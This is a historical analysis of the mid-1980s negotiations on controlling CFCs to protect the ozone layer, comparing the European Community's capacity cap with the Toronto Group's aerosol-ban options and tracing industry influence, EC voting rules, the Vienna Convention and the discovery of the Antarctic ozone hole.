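Both sides argued over figures from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose reporting companies covered Western Europe, most of the Americas, Australia and Japan. According to the European Commission's *Some Observations on the Alternative Control Measures Proposed for Article 2* (1985), these companies' sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 for aerosols fell from 432 kilotonnes (thousand tonnes) in 1976 to 212 in 1983, while sales for other uses rose from 318 to 433, or about 4.5 per cent a year. The Commission assumed slower growth of 3 per cent a year from then on.

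If every country had banned CFC aerosols completely in 1983, total sales would have dropped at once from 645 to 433 kilotonnes. With sales for foam, refrigeration and solvents growing at 3 per cent a year, the total would have returned to 645 kilotonnes after *n* years, where 433 × 1.03ⁿ = 645, which gives *n* ≈ 13.5. At the 4.5 per cent growth of the previous seven years, it would have taken nine years.

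The Commission proposed treating a world cap as 1.55 times current output, because the Community's capacity was about 1.55 times its production. This gives a ceiling of 1,000 kilotonnes. If aerosol use stayed at 212 kilotonnes, other uses could grow to 788 kilotonnes before total sales reached the ceiling. At 3 per cent growth a year, that would take about 20 years, until 2003, and the cap would not have reduced sales before then.

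The table compares three cases, in kilotonnes a year, with non-aerosol uses growing at 3 per cent in each.

| Year | No new controls, aerosol use flat | Complete aerosol ban, no cap | Cap of 1,000, aerosol use flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 645 | 433 | 645 |
| 2000 | 928 | 716 | 928 |
| 2010 | 1,174 | 962 | 1,000 |
| 2030 | 1,949 | 1,737 | 1,000 |
| 2050 | 3,349 | 3,137 | 1,000 |

Comparing annual sales understates the benefit of a ban, because CFCs accumulate and the ozone layer responds more to the total released than to any one year's sales. If all CFCs escaped in the year of their sale, total releases since 1983 would have stayed lower under a ban without a cap than under a cap until about 2028. In 2000 the total would have been 27 per cent lower. After 2028 it would have been higher under the ban alone, by a margin that grew every year.

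A ban and a cap together would have done better than either alone. With the cap in place, adding a complete aerosol ban would have cut total releases by the same 27 per cent up to 2000 but by only 8 per cent up to 2050. Delegates had good reason to want the ban if they were worried about the next two decades, and the cap if they were worried about the middle of the next century.

These figures make the cap look better than it was, for two reasons. First, the 1,000-kilotonne ceiling was only an illustration. The Community's text would have frozen each country at its existing capacity, and nobody knew total world capacity because the manufacturers' association and UNEP had both failed to get data from countries outside the reporting system. Second, the ceiling was well above past production, at a third more than the reporting companies had sold in 1976. The CCOL's estimate of a 3 to 5 per cent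 loss assumed constant production at 1977 rates, so emissions would have exceeded those behind the estimate if production had grown to the cap and stayed there.

The Commission also argued that the Community's cap of 480,000 tonnes was a real constraint. It calculated that Community producers could reach the cap by 2000 if non-aerosol sales kept growing at their 1976–83 rate and aerosol and export sales stayed constant. Sales figures up to 1982 support this calculation. Non-aerosol sales had grown by about 6 per cent a year, and at that rate would have filled the spare capacity around 2001. But at the 3 per cent growth that the Commission assumed for the rest of the world, the Community would not have reached its cap until about 2019.

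### What each proposal asked of its sponsors

The table compares the limits in each text with actual Community sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1982, in tonnes, to show how much each text would have required. It takes 1976 as the peak year because the European Commission's series begins then.

| Proposal | Final limit | Sales in 1982 | Cut required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community package, aerosols | 123,840 | 111,712 | None |
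| Option 1, aerosols | 35,383 | 111,712 | 76,329 |
| Option 2, aerosols | Essential uses only | 111,712 | Nearly all |
| Option 3, aerosols | 53,074 | 111,712 | 58,638 |
| Option 4, all uses | 195,215 | 206,762 | 11,547 |

The Community's own proposal would not have forced it to make further cuts. Its producers were far below the capacity cap, and its aerosol firms had already cut some 12,000 tonnes more than the 30 per cent target required. In a February 1985 paper, the Commission wrongly stated that the aerosol limit meant no increase in the Community above the 1981 level. The limit was about 7,700 tonnes higher than aerosol sales had been in 1981.

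In the table, option 4 required a cut of less than 6 per cent, which the Community could have made in sprays, foam or refrigeration. The table does not allow for growth, however, and the limit covered the fastest-growing uses. If non-aerosol sales had kept growing at 6 per cent a year and aerosol sales had stayed flat, the Community would have had to cut about 68,000 tonnes to meet the limit in 1990, nearly as much as under option 1. The limit would also have covered CFC-113 and CFC-114, of which the Community made almost 45,000 tonnes in 1982. This could help explain why the Community did not take up option 4, although the records of the meetings do not give its reasons.

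The Toronto Group was in much the same position. Most of its members had already banned or restricted CFC sprays, so the aerosol options required little new action. Switzerland had further to go. In 1980 its aerosol fillers still used about 65 per cent as much CFC as in 1977, which was too much even for the two-year target in options 1 and 3. The aerosol options also did not require any member to limit CFC use in foam, refrigeration or solvents, which Canada and the United States had refused to do in 1983.

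Each side therefore proposed largely what it had already done. In January 1985 the Americans openly defended this, saying that the multi-option format would reward governments for past action. In the Community's view, this put the cost of conversion on European firms and set no limit on American growth in other CFC uses.

### The case against the cap

At the October session, several experts asked what a production capacity cap would reduce. They would consider it a remedy only if it had an effect on the ozone layer within five years. They also asked what would stop production from moving to countries without a cap, and whether the cap would give existing producers a monopoly. One expert said the cap would treat countries unequally, since a producer already running near full capacity would have no room to grow.

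The Community's expert answered that governments could enforce a cap by licensing each company. The Community had monitored its imports and had seen little demand shift to foreign suppliers. Producers' market shares were not guaranteed, he said, because the Community also encouraged CFC-free substitutes. He had no specific proposal yet for countries with no CFC plants. The exemption for developing countries appeared in the Community's text the following January.

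The American expert made the fullest attack on the cap at the January session:

- The ceiling was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect.
- When it did take effect, countries would have to limit uses such as refrigeration, which were more essential than sprays and had fewer substitutes.
- The cap did not address changes in the distribution of ozone by altitude.
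- It placed no restriction on trade, and so might not limit world emissions.
- It would freeze market shares to the disadvantage of developing countries.

Judged by the October assessment, the first of these points was the weakest. If methane and the other gases kept rising, serious ozone loss required decades of growth in CFCs, and a cap of 1,000 kilotonnes would have stopped that growth around 2003, well short of a sevenfold increase. The American claim was stronger if methane did not keep rising, or if the models were missing something. The point about refrigeration is arithmetically correct. A country that reached its cap in 2003 with its spray industry intact could still have made an easy cut, but if it had refused to do so in 1985, it might well have refused again.

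The Community's expert replied that countries could cut back in an orderly way if they ever had to, and that trade was irrelevant because the convention was meant to apply worldwide. The point about trade depended on every producing country joining, but a protocol binds only the countries that ratify it.

Speaking for the six sponsors, the Canadian expert added that the known alternatives to CFCs in foam and refrigeration were expensive, whereas the alternatives for sprays were cheaper than CFCs. He also warned that a worldwide cap could transfer money from developing countries to CFC producers in rich ones, since countries without their own plants would have to keep buying from the capped producers.

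Because spray substitutes were cheap, the Toronto Group also faced the awkward question of whether a protocol was needed. In October one expert had cited an American study of the savings from substitutes and suggested that market forces might make a protocol unnecessary. Others answered that markets did not work so automatically and differed from country to country. Community aerosol sales had fallen every year since 1976, but by only 4 per cent between 1981 and 1982, compared with 8 per cent a year earlier. Worldwide aerosol use then rose in 1983, according to UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, so market forces were not eliminating it.

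The Canadian expert overstated the health risk when he said that a 2.5 per cent ozone loss could add 5 million skin cancer cases and 10,000 deaths a year. By UNEP's 1981 figures, such a loss would eventually raise non-melanoma skin cancers by roughly 8 to 15 per cent. For that increase to add 5 million cases a year, there would already have to be more than 30 million a year, which is not credible. The 5 million figure was probably a slip or a total over many years.

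### The case against the aerosol ban

The Community's strongest argument was that the multi-option proposal "essentially amounted to a ban" on CFCs in aerosols and did not address the long-term problem. The compound growth in the table supports this for options 1 and 2. Even the agreed parts of the draft protocol included an article recognising that growth in other uses might offset the reductions. The Toronto Group replied that a spray ban was a first step that would allow time for research and did not exclude later controls.

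At the same session the European Council of Chemical Manufacturers' Federations (CEFIC), the industry's lobby, presented model calculations by Guy Brasseur and A. de Rudder of the Institut d'Aéronomie de Belgique. They had used a one-dimensional model, which treats the whole atmosphere as a single vertical column, to compare the effects of different worldwide rules as several gases rose together. CEFIC reported three main conclusions:

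- The threat to the ozone layer would be distant even with significant growth in CFCs.
- If sustained growth later required action, a production capacity cap would contain it, and an aerosol ban would add little to the cap's protection.
- An aerosol ban alone would not protect the ozone layer in the long term if CFC use kept growing.

Although the industry had an interest in these results, the last two agree with simple arithmetic. Adding a ban to the cap would have cut total releases up to 2050 by only about 8 per cent. CEFIC's conclusions from the results were weak, however, because a ban that added little benefit by 2050 could still have added a large one by 2000. The summary also did not account for the value of lower chlorine levels while scientists were still testing whether their models were right. Nor could a single-column model show whether ozone loss would be worse in some places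 than in others.

The Commission put the case more bluntly in its paper of 27 February 1985. It cited the October assessment and a November 1984 *Nature* paper by Prather, McElroy and Wofsy, and called the Toronto Group's approach "a multi-option to disaster". The Commission calculated that if aerosol use stayed at its 1983 level and other uses grew at 3 per cent, production would reach 1,800 kilotonnes before 2030, nearly three times the 1983 figure. A complete aerosol ban would have postponed that level by only about four years.

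The paper also criticised each option separately. Options 1 and 2 placed no limit on other uses. Option 3 capped production capacity but let a country import CFCs freely from countries that had chosen differently. Option 4 limited what a country used but not what it produced, so its factories could expand to supply the others. The Commission said the resulting mix of controls would give some countries commercial advantages over others.

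The objections to options 1 and 2 were sound. The objection to option 3 also applied in part to the Community's own text, which did not restrict imports either, as the Commission's summary table showed. The Community could reply that with every party capped, there would be no uncapped party to import from, but a country could still have imported from states outside the protocol or from developing countries that used the exemption.

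The Commission also defended the cap by arguing that officials could check a few producers far more easily than thousands of users, and that limiting total supply would let firms find the cheapest way to reduce their CFC use. This was a good argument for a cap, but the Community had set its own so high that firms would have no reason to reduce their use for years.

The Commission's arguments showed that cutting aerosol use by 70 or 80 per cent was not enough, but not that it would do harm. The Toronto Group's arguments likewise showed that a production cap was not enough, and only one of its four options included a cap. Delegates noticed this in January. One said that both approaches had shortcomings, that the biggest producers needed to agree, and that smaller producers should not try to impose their views. Four experts wanted to send both proposals to the diplomatic conference, and the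 working group did so, printing them as alternatives.

### The Vienna conference

The conference met in Vienna from 18 to 22 March 1985. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) lists 36 participating states, including all ten members of the Community. The three non-governmental observers all represented business: CEFIC, the International Chamber of Commerce and the Federation of European Aerosol Associations. In his opening speech, Tolba contrasted the treaty with earlier ones on endangered species and polluted seas, which governments had adopted only after the damage was visible. He also pointed to the growth in CFC output, which had risen about 7 per cent in 1983 after years of decline.

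In one dispute left over from the working group, the Community wanted the right to become a party in its own name without conditions. According to the European Commission's *Negotiations for a Global Framework Convention* (1985), the United States wanted at least one member state to join first, and the Soviet Union wanted a majority to. The Americans feared that the Community would be able to carry out only some of a party's obligations. In January the Commission suggested that an organisation could join alone if it accepted every obligation, and would otherwise need at least one member state to join at the same time. The convention allowed an organisation to join without any of its members, as the American delegation acknowledged in a declaration about voting rights.

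The conference adopted the convention on 22 March. Countries agreed to cooperate in research, monitoring and information exchange, and to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that harmed or were likely to harm the ozone layer. The text set no limit on CFCs, and negotiators had removed a specific mention of them from the preamble in January 1984. Each country would act "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". One expert at the January session took this phrase to mean that a country satisfied with its existing laws need not pass new ones.

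No protocol accompanied the convention. The working group had recommended that delegates set time aside in Vienna to finish one, but the two sides did not settle the control article. The conference passed a resolution that asked UNEP to convene a new working group and authorised a diplomatic conference on a CFC protocol, "if possible in 1987". The new group was to consider both short-term and long-term strategies to control "global production, emissions and use", so neither side had to give up its approach. It was also to take account of the CCOL's next report and a large scientific assessment that the World Meteorological Organization was preparing. The resolution asked interested governments to sponsor a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, so that governments could argue from the same projections.

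The resolution urged all states and regional organisations to control their CFC emissions until a protocol took effect, "by any means at their disposal, including controls on production or use". Under this wording, the United States could point to its spray ban and the Community to its capacity cap. The resolution also acknowledged that existing precautionary measures might not be sufficient, which went further than the Commission had in 1983, when it found no need to change its policy.

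Japan and Spain limited even this commitment in UNEP's *Declarations made at the time of adoption of the Final Act* (1985). Japan said that countries should wait for the CCOL's results before deciding whether to continue work on a protocol, and that each country should choose its own way to control emissions. Spain, which was about to join the Community, said the appeal addressed only individual countries and gave regional organisations no role in controlling them.

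The Community and seven of its member states signed the convention on 22 March, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1985)644* (1985). Britain had not yet signed, but on 28 March the environment minister William Waldegrave told the House of Commons that it expected to do so shortly. He described the convention as "fully compatible" with the Community's policy of preventing environmental damage rather than curing it (Hansard, 1985).

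## Who set the Community's position: producers, member states and Council rules

In January 1985 the European Community proposed a protocol that would have required nothing new of its own members. All ten governments supported the text, although Denmark had welcomed the Nordic spray-can proposal in 1983 and the Netherlands had offered its own article on controls in October 1984. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator from 1985, told the US Senate that the Community's position rested largely on the data and arguments of a few big chemical companies, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and West Germany's Hoechst.

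The companies had strong reasons to prefer the Community's text, and they had good access to officials. The Council's voting rules also mattered, because they allowed a single government to stop the Community from going further than its 1980 Decision.

### The producers and their idle plant

In 1977, according to Kendall and colleagues, ten companies made the Community's CFCs: three in West Germany, two each in Britain, France and the Netherlands, and one in Italy. All belonged to large multinational groups, for which CFCs were a small business. CFC production employed about 2,300 people, and sales were worth about 177 million units of account (the Community's accounting currency), or roughly 218 million dollars.

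In November 1985 the European Commission published the producers' figures for CFC-11 and CFC-12. The table compares output, including a small quantity of imports, with the Community's annual production capacity of 480,000 tonnes.

| Year | Output (tonnes) | Share of capacity | Exports outside the Community (tonnes) | Exports as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 288,979 | 60% | 81,999 | 28% |
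| 1983 | 310,193 | 65% | 91,229 | 30% |
| 1984 | 322,209 | 67% | 103,420 | 32% |

Exports accounted for two-thirds of the growth in sales between 1982 and 1984. They grew by 26 per cent, while sales within the Community grew by 5 per cent.

A ban on CFC spray cans would have hurt these producers badly. CFC plants run continuously and are uneconomic at half capacity. Kendall and colleagues estimated that a ban on most CFC sprays would push average output below 40 per cent of capacity, which they thought too low for such plants to be viable. On 1983 figures, output without the 113,895 tonnes that went into sprays in the Community would have been 41 per cent of capacity, even if exports had not fallen. Three of the Toronto Group's four options would also have limited exports of CFCs for sprays.

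A cap on production capacity left the firms free to use their idle plant. Each extra tonne helped pay for equipment they already owned, and the cap did not restrict exports. If other governments also accepted the cap, fewer importing countries would build their own plants, although the Community's text partly exempted developing countries.

The firms also gave up little by promising not to build new plants. UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986) summarises a workshop on CFC controls that UNEP held in Rome in May 1986. Donald Strobach of DuPont, the largest American producer, said there that American industry knew of no plans to expand CFC-11 and CFC-12 capacity in the United States, Europe or Japan. John Mills, speaking for CEFIC, the industry's European lobby, said that the prospect of more regulation deterred firms from investing in new plants.

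The cap was loose, but it would still have limited output eventually, perhaps sooner than the Commission expected. The Commission estimated that producers might reach the cap by 2000, assuming that exports would not grow. If output had kept rising by about 16,600 tonnes a year, as it did from 1982 to 1984, it would have reached the 480,000-tonne cap around 1994, though two years of growth are a weak basis for a forecast.

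Community output of CFC-113 and CFC-114, which the cap did not cover, rose from 23,524 tonnes in 1976 to 53,568 tonnes in 1984. The Council of the European Communities later described its own controls of 1980 and 1982 as "of limited effect" in the preamble to its *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991).

### How industry reached governments

Officials depended on the producers for figures. No country had more than two companies selling CFCs, so a national total would have let each firm work out its rival's sales. The firms therefore sent their returns to independent accountants, who released only Community totals. These showed the Commission whether the Community had met its 30 per cent target for sprays, but outsiders could not tell from them which country's plants stood idle or exported most.

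Benedick called the companies' data self-serving. The Commission did rely on them, but the Toronto Group also argued from figures that an industry association had collected. The European totals did not especially help industry's case, since they showed what the Commission called in 1982 a "serious increase" in CFC use outside sprays. The Commission, like the Americans, relied on the CCOL for its view of the ozone layer.

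Benedick also said that company executives often served on official delegations in Europe. UNEP's lists of participants for three meetings give employers, so his claim can be checked there. The table uses UNEP's *List of Participants* (1985) for the Vienna conference, the Rome workshop report, and UNEP's *Conference of Plenipotentiaries on the Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons to the Vienna Convention* (1987), a provisional list for Montreal.

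| Delegation | Vienna conference, March 1985 | Rome workshop, May 1986 | Montreal conference, September 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | None listed | Atochem manager, the only French expert | The same Atochem manager, as adviser |
| West Germany | Two men from the chemical industry association | One expert from the chemical company Kali-Chemie | Delegation not yet listed |
| Italy | None listed | One expert from the chemical company Montefluos | None listed |
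| Britain | None listed | One chemist from a firm at Avonmouth | None listed |

Benedick's claim holds for France. Maurice Verhille of Atochem attended the Rome workshop as "Environment and Market Expert for France", and UNEP's *List of Participants* (1987) also places him on the French delegation in Vienna in February 1987. West Germany took industry representatives to both the workshop and a treaty conference. The claim fits Britain less well, because the only British company chemist attended a technical workshop, to which many countries sent industry experts.

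The lists may still understate industry's part. Katsuo Imazeki of Japan was listed in Rome under the Japanese aerosol industry association, but the Vienna and Montreal lists describe him as a researcher at the trade ministry. The Americans also brought industry people. Strobach was on their Rome delegation, along with an economist from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaigning group.

The British government had other channels to industry. In October 1987 the minister Colin Moynihan said that the environment department had "kept in close touch" with the makers and users of CFCs during the negotiations (Hansard, 1987). ICI also had observer status on the government's stratospheric ozone research group. Officials could therefore hear the company's views regularly without giving it a seat at the talks.

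Benedick says that the Americans came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. The story rests on his word, and he was a party to the dispute. Verhille's place on the French delegation makes it plausible that Atochem drafted papers for officials, but that does not show that the other governments adopted the company's draft unchanged.

CEFIC also had direct access to the negotiations. UNEP recorded that CEFIC and the European aerosol federation attended sessions of the working group that wrote the Vienna Convention, and CEFIC sent three observers to the conference in March 1985. One was Mills, whose address on the Rome list is ICI's Mond Division in Cheshire. In Rome his colleague Mark Bentley, a consultant to CEFIC, argued that forecasts of CFC demand were seldom accurate for more than five years ahead. Mills added that two years of 7 per cent growth in world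 production were too few to establish a trend.

British officials in Rome generally agreed with industry. Mark Ambler, of the trade department, endorsed Strobach's criticism of an American study that had found savings from the spray ban. Fiona McConnell, of the environment department, thought it very unwise to present any particular growth rates as a consensus, and said the workshop should not pass judgement on the CCOL's latest assessment. This agreement does not prove that industry wrote the British position, since the forecasts were weak, but the uncertainty still helped those who opposed new controls.

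Falkner (2005) writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont in the United States, like ICI in Britain, played an important part in shaping its government's negotiating position.

### Divisions among the member states

Britain, France and Italy opposed further controls most consistently. Britain rejected both control articles in the Nordic draft in 1983, France objected to discussing the draft at all, and Italy wanted to leave CFC rules to a later agreement. All three countries had CFC producers, and each had a producer's employee or a company chemist among its experts in Rome.

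The Netherlands had two CFC producers but still wanted more controls. Its government had paid for extensive research on dimethyl ether, an alternative propellant, which indicated that the substance was safe. At the Rome workshop, Willem Kakebeeke of the Dutch environment ministry wanted participants to adopt the CCOL's conclusions, which McConnell opposed, and to use the growth forecasts that British officials distrusted. The Dutch and British governments therefore contradicted each other in front of the Americans, although they belonged to the same negotiating bloc.

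Denmark, which favoured the strictest controls in the Community, had no CFC producers to protect. Belgium also had none, but it had opposed the Nordic spray ban in 1983, and its only expert in Rome came from Recticel, a foam manufacturer. Some other governments took little part. Ireland, for example, sent a single diplomat to Vienna in 1985 and had declined the invitation to Montreal by early September 1987.

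West Germany changed its position more than once. It had once proposed restrictions that the Community rejected, but in 1983 it did not comment on the Nordic draft. Its delegation to Vienna in March 1985 included two industry representatives. One of them, Hans Bräutigam, represented Kali-Chemie in Rome in May 1986. Neither man was on the German list for the Vienna session of February 1987, by which time West Germany was moving back towards tighter controls.

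Two events in 1986 probably helped change West Germany's position. The Chernobyl reactor accident in April made the environment a leading issue in German politics, and in June the government set up a separate environment ministry. Until then the interior ministry had been responsible for the environment, and one of its officials had sat beside the industry representatives in Vienna. The timing fits, but it does not show how much each event contributed or how far the new evidence on ozone would have moved Bonn anyway.

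### Unanimity and the presidency

Lomas explains in *Environmental Protection, Economic Conflict and the European Community* that the Treaty of Rome, the Community's founding treaty, did not mention the environment until 1987. Until then, ministers based environmental laws on two of its general articles. Article 100 allowed them to align national laws that directly affected the common market, and Article 235 allowed them to act where the treaty gave no specific power. Both articles required every government to agree.

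The use of Article 100 as the legal basis for Community environmental laws affected their content as well as the voting. The argument for using it was that firms could compete fairly only if they faced the same environmental rules. The Toronto Group's multi-option proposal conflicted with that reasoning because it would have let Community members choose different controls.

The unanimity rule favoured whichever government wanted the least change, because the 1980 and 1982 Decisions stayed in force until the Council replaced them. Any government content with those Decisions could block a new proposal, so a government that wanted stricter controls had to persuade all the others. The Community's text of January 1985 therefore contained what all ten member states had already accepted at home.

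Reviews did not remove this advantage. In December 1979 ministers undertook to return to the subject by 30 June 1981 (Hansard, 1979). In 1981 they asked the Commission to consider a larger cut in spray use, among other things, according to a paper circulated by UNEP. In June 1982 the Commission advised against any change of policy, and the Decision that ministers adopted later that year contained no larger cut. In November 1985 the Commission postponed its next full review, due by the end of that year, to the second half of 1986 to use a large international report on ozone and the CCOL's next assessment. The reason was sensible, but the old policy continued in the meantime.

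Ministers also set the Commission's instructions for the treaty talks, so the Community's negotiators could not easily trade concessions on the spot. The decision authorising the Commission to negotiate on CFCs dates from 24 November 1986, a week before the talks opened in Geneva (EU Monitor, *Authorization of the Commission to participate in the negotiations for a protocol*, 1986). On the second day of the talks, the Community submitted model articles for a protocol but warned that they did not necessarily represent its position (European Community, 1986).

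The Single European Act, a treaty that came into force on 1 July 1987, gave the Community explicit powers over the environment under a new Article 130S, which still required unanimity. Another new provision, Article 100A, allowed a qualified majority of 54 out of 76 votes to pass measures for the common market. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany had 10 votes each, Spain 8, and the other seven members between 2 and 5.

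Majority voting would have ended any single government's veto, but Britain, France and Italy could still have blocked a CFC measure together. They had 30 votes, which left 46 for everyone else, eight short of the required majority. If one of the three had changed sides, the other two would have needed at least three more votes to block. In any case, the Council used Article 130S when it approved the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, as the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 October 1988* (1988) shows.

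The Council's presidency rotates among the member states every six months. The government that holds it chairs the ministers' meetings, sets the agenda and speaks for the member states as a group. Britain, the most outspoken opponent of the Nordic draft, held the presidency in the second half of 1986. Belgium, which had mixed views, held it in the first half of 1987, and Denmark, the draft's strongest supporter in the Community, held it in the second half.

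On 19 March 1987, during the Belgian presidency, ministers agreed guidelines that included cuts for the first time. Hansard (1987) describes them as a freeze on CFC production, followed by a percentage reduction and regular reviews. The change of presidency may have made this easier, because the presidency decides how hard to press a reluctant government and when to bring a proposal to ministers. But the presidency has no extra votes, and Britain also had to agree to the guidelines. In July ministers praised the Commission's work with all three presidencies (Hansard, 1987).

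### The quarrel over the Community's signature

The Community's member states were united in the legal dispute over whether the Community could join the ozone treaty in its own name. The dispute became acute at the Vienna session of January 1984. In October, the European Commission asked ministers to reject both the American condition, that at least one member state join the treaty, and the Soviet condition, that a majority join.

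The draft treaty used the phrase "regional economic integration organisation" to avoid naming the Community. The Commission had taken the phrase from a 1979 convention on air pollution. The Soviet Union wanted to let such an organisation sign only if most of its members had, a condition that came from the Law of the Sea Convention. Both the United States and the Soviet bloc had accepted the 1979 convention without a condition of this kind. The Commission thought Moscow was pursuing a wider campaign to treat such organisations as legally subordinate to their members.

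It gave three main reasons for refusing:

- The Law of the Sea Convention was a package of rights and duties, so a state that stayed outside might use an organisation to enjoy the rights without accepting the duties. The ozone treaty contained duties that benefited everyone, and this risk did not arise.
- The presence of one member state would give other countries no real guarantee that the rest of the Community would comply.
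- A condition of this kind would make the Community a "perpetual legal minor", unable to use its own powers without help from its members.

The second argument was a good one, because if Luxembourg had been the only member state to join, it could not have enforced the treaty in Britain or France. The Americans still feared that the Community could not carry out every obligation by itself, and according to the European Commission they saw their request for one member state to join as already a compromise.

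The Commission's legal argument also limited what dissenting governments could do. The Community and its members each held some powers over the ozone layer, so in the Commission's view no member state could take on the whole treaty alone. It held that a government that signed without the Community would breach the Treaty of Rome and could face legal proceedings. By this reasoning, Denmark could not simply have left the common position and joined a protocol with the Toronto Group.

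Ministers approved the Commission's hard line on 23 October 1984. That position failed, and on 16 January 1985 the Commission asked for permission to offer its compromise clause at the session opening five days later. The Commission valued the new wording because it let the Community itself decide how to divide the obligations with its members.

The negotiators also disagreed over how many votes the Community should have. The draft convention gave it one vote for each member state that was party to the treaty. The Soviet Union proposed limiting it to a single vote on matters within its exclusive powers, and the Commission's representative refused at once. Brussels took these questions seriously enough to include the head of the Commission's Legal Service and two of its legal advisers in the Community's eleven-member delegation to the Vienna conference in March 1985.

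### The defenders' case

The Community's defenders could point to real costs. Kendall and colleagues estimated in 1978 that a spray ban would put at risk up to 3,000 of the aerosol industry's 43,000 jobs, and perhaps 800 jobs in CFC manufacture and the processes that depended on it. It could also close mines producing fluorspar, a raw material for CFCs, and eliminate up to 2,000 jobs, mostly in rural areas with little other work. They thought a ban with three years' notice would cost the aerosol industry at most 10 per cent of its added value each year, and one with five years' notice at most 5 per cent. These costs would have fallen hard on certain firms and villages but been modest for the Community as a whole.

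The American evidence on costs was disputed. At the Rome workshop, John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency presented a study by the consultants ICF, which found that American firms had saved $165 million by switching from CFCs to hydrocarbon propellants. A second study, by JACA, had reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. Strobach said that hydrocarbon sprays had caused consumers little extra harm, but that serious accidents in filling plants and warehouses had raised insurance costs. Richard Knollys, of the European aerosol federation, added that some factories could not use flammable propellants because of their location.

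The case against controls was stronger for uses other than sprays. No other gas insulated as well in rigid foam, and the alternatives for soft foam and solvents posed health or safety problems. The most promising replacements were new CFCs containing hydrogen, which break down more easily before they reach the stratosphere. By 1980 DuPont had identified several that would work in some uses (DuPont 1986). But in Rome DuPont's Paul Halter said the company had not managed to manufacture them successfully and expected them to cost three to six times as much as existing CFCs. Mills estimated eight to ten times as much.

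These estimates supported a gradual approach to foam and refrigeration, but not the Community's cap. George Strongylis of the European Commission, who chaired the workshop's session on technology, concluded that innovation closely followed the price of CFCs. The Community's loose cap would not have raised that price for years.

Some Europeans also distrusted American motives. The University of Leicester's short chronology *Ozone and CFC's* notes that fears for the ozone layer in 1970 and 1971 centred on supersonic airliners such as Concorde, which Britain and France were building together, and a planned Boeing rival. Congress stopped funding the Boeing aircraft in 1971, and New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until 1977, mainly because of noise. When Americans then warned that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, people in London and Paris could suspect another attempt to damage a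 European industry on environmental grounds.

The suspicion had a more immediate basis in the CFC trade. The United States had already paid to convert its spray industry, and European producers earned a growing share of their sales abroad. After DuPont backed international limits in 1986, some in the European industry thought that American firms had substitutes ready and wanted to take over those export markets. The cost estimates from Rome count against this theory, because DuPont could not yet make its substitutes economically and the spokesman for Europe's own producers expected them to be even more expensive.

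## March 1985 to November 1986: the ozone hole, the new assessment and the workshops

The Vienna resolution left governments waiting for a new scientific assessment and a workshop on controls before they resumed work on a protocol. Over the next eighteen months, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and then scientists from both camps agreed on a common set of forecasts and American industry stopped opposing international limits.

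### The Antarctic ozone hole

British scientists had measured ozone in Antarctica since 1957. They had stations at Halley, on an ice shelf at 76° south, and on the Argentine Islands, at 65° south. They used the Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. The weaker that wavelength is relative to the other, the more ozone lies overhead. The British Antarctic Survey, which ran the stations, points out that scientists had used the same make of instrument since the 1930s, so they could attribute changes in the readings to the atmosphere rather than to a change of method.

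In May 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone had fallen considerably. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, Britain's public research funder. In UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986), the Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer (CCOL) estimated that October values had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957, mostly since the mid-1970s. The change at the Argentine Islands was smaller, according to the scientific review *Antarctic Ozone Changes*. Satellite data later confirmed the loss over the whole Antarctic region.

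In 1983 the CCOL had estimated that CFCs would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 3 to 5 per cent. The loss over Halley was many times larger and had taken about a decade, but it was confined to one region and one season.

The discovery did not settle the dispute, because no model had predicted it and nobody could yet prove the cause. Most forecasts came from models of a single column of air at 30° north, and Farman and colleagues criticised treating these as global estimates. They saw no apparent change in the circulation of the lower stratosphere, so they looked for a chemical cause and suggested that extreme cold made Antarctic air unusually sensitive to rising chlorine. Other scientists thought that winds might be bringing up air with little ozone, or that solar activity had produced extra nitrogen compounds. Expeditions in 1987 showed that chlorine was responsible, but that it acted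 through reactions on cloud particles, which Farman's team had not proposed.

Until then, opponents of controls could reasonably say that the unexplained ozone hole over Antarctica was a poor basis for regulating products such as hairspray elsewhere. But their own case relied on forecasts of small ozone losses from the kind of model that had failed to predict the hole.

A publicly funded British institute discovered the ozone hole while Britain was the Community's most outspoken opponent of controls. The discovery did not change British policy at once. At the Rome workshop in May 1986, British officials declined to endorse CCOL conclusions that included the 40 per cent loss.

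### The 1985–86 assessment

Work on a much larger assessment had begun before Farman and colleagues published. The resulting report, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985), runs to three volumes and had seven sponsors: three American agencies (NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration), the World Meteorological Organization, UNEP, the European Commission and West Germany's research ministry. NASA coordinated it. About 150 scientists from eleven countries contributed, according to the opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*, by Cox, Wofsy and colleagues. Five of the countries belonged to the Community: Belgium, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany. Working groups drafted the chapters at more than 30 small meetings, and reviewers examined the drafts at Les Diablerets, Switzerland, in July 1985.

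CFC-11 and CFC-12 were accumulating in the atmosphere by about 5 per cent a year. Cox and colleagues put their average lifetimes at about 75 and 110 years. These figures are enough to estimate the cut that would stop the build-up:

- The atmosphere destroys about 1/110, or 0.9 per cent, of its CFC-12 each year.
- For the total to grow by 5 per cent despite this loss, annual releases must equal about 5.9 per cent of the total.
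- To hold the total steady, releases would have to fall from 5.9 to 0.9 per cent, a cut of about 85 per cent.

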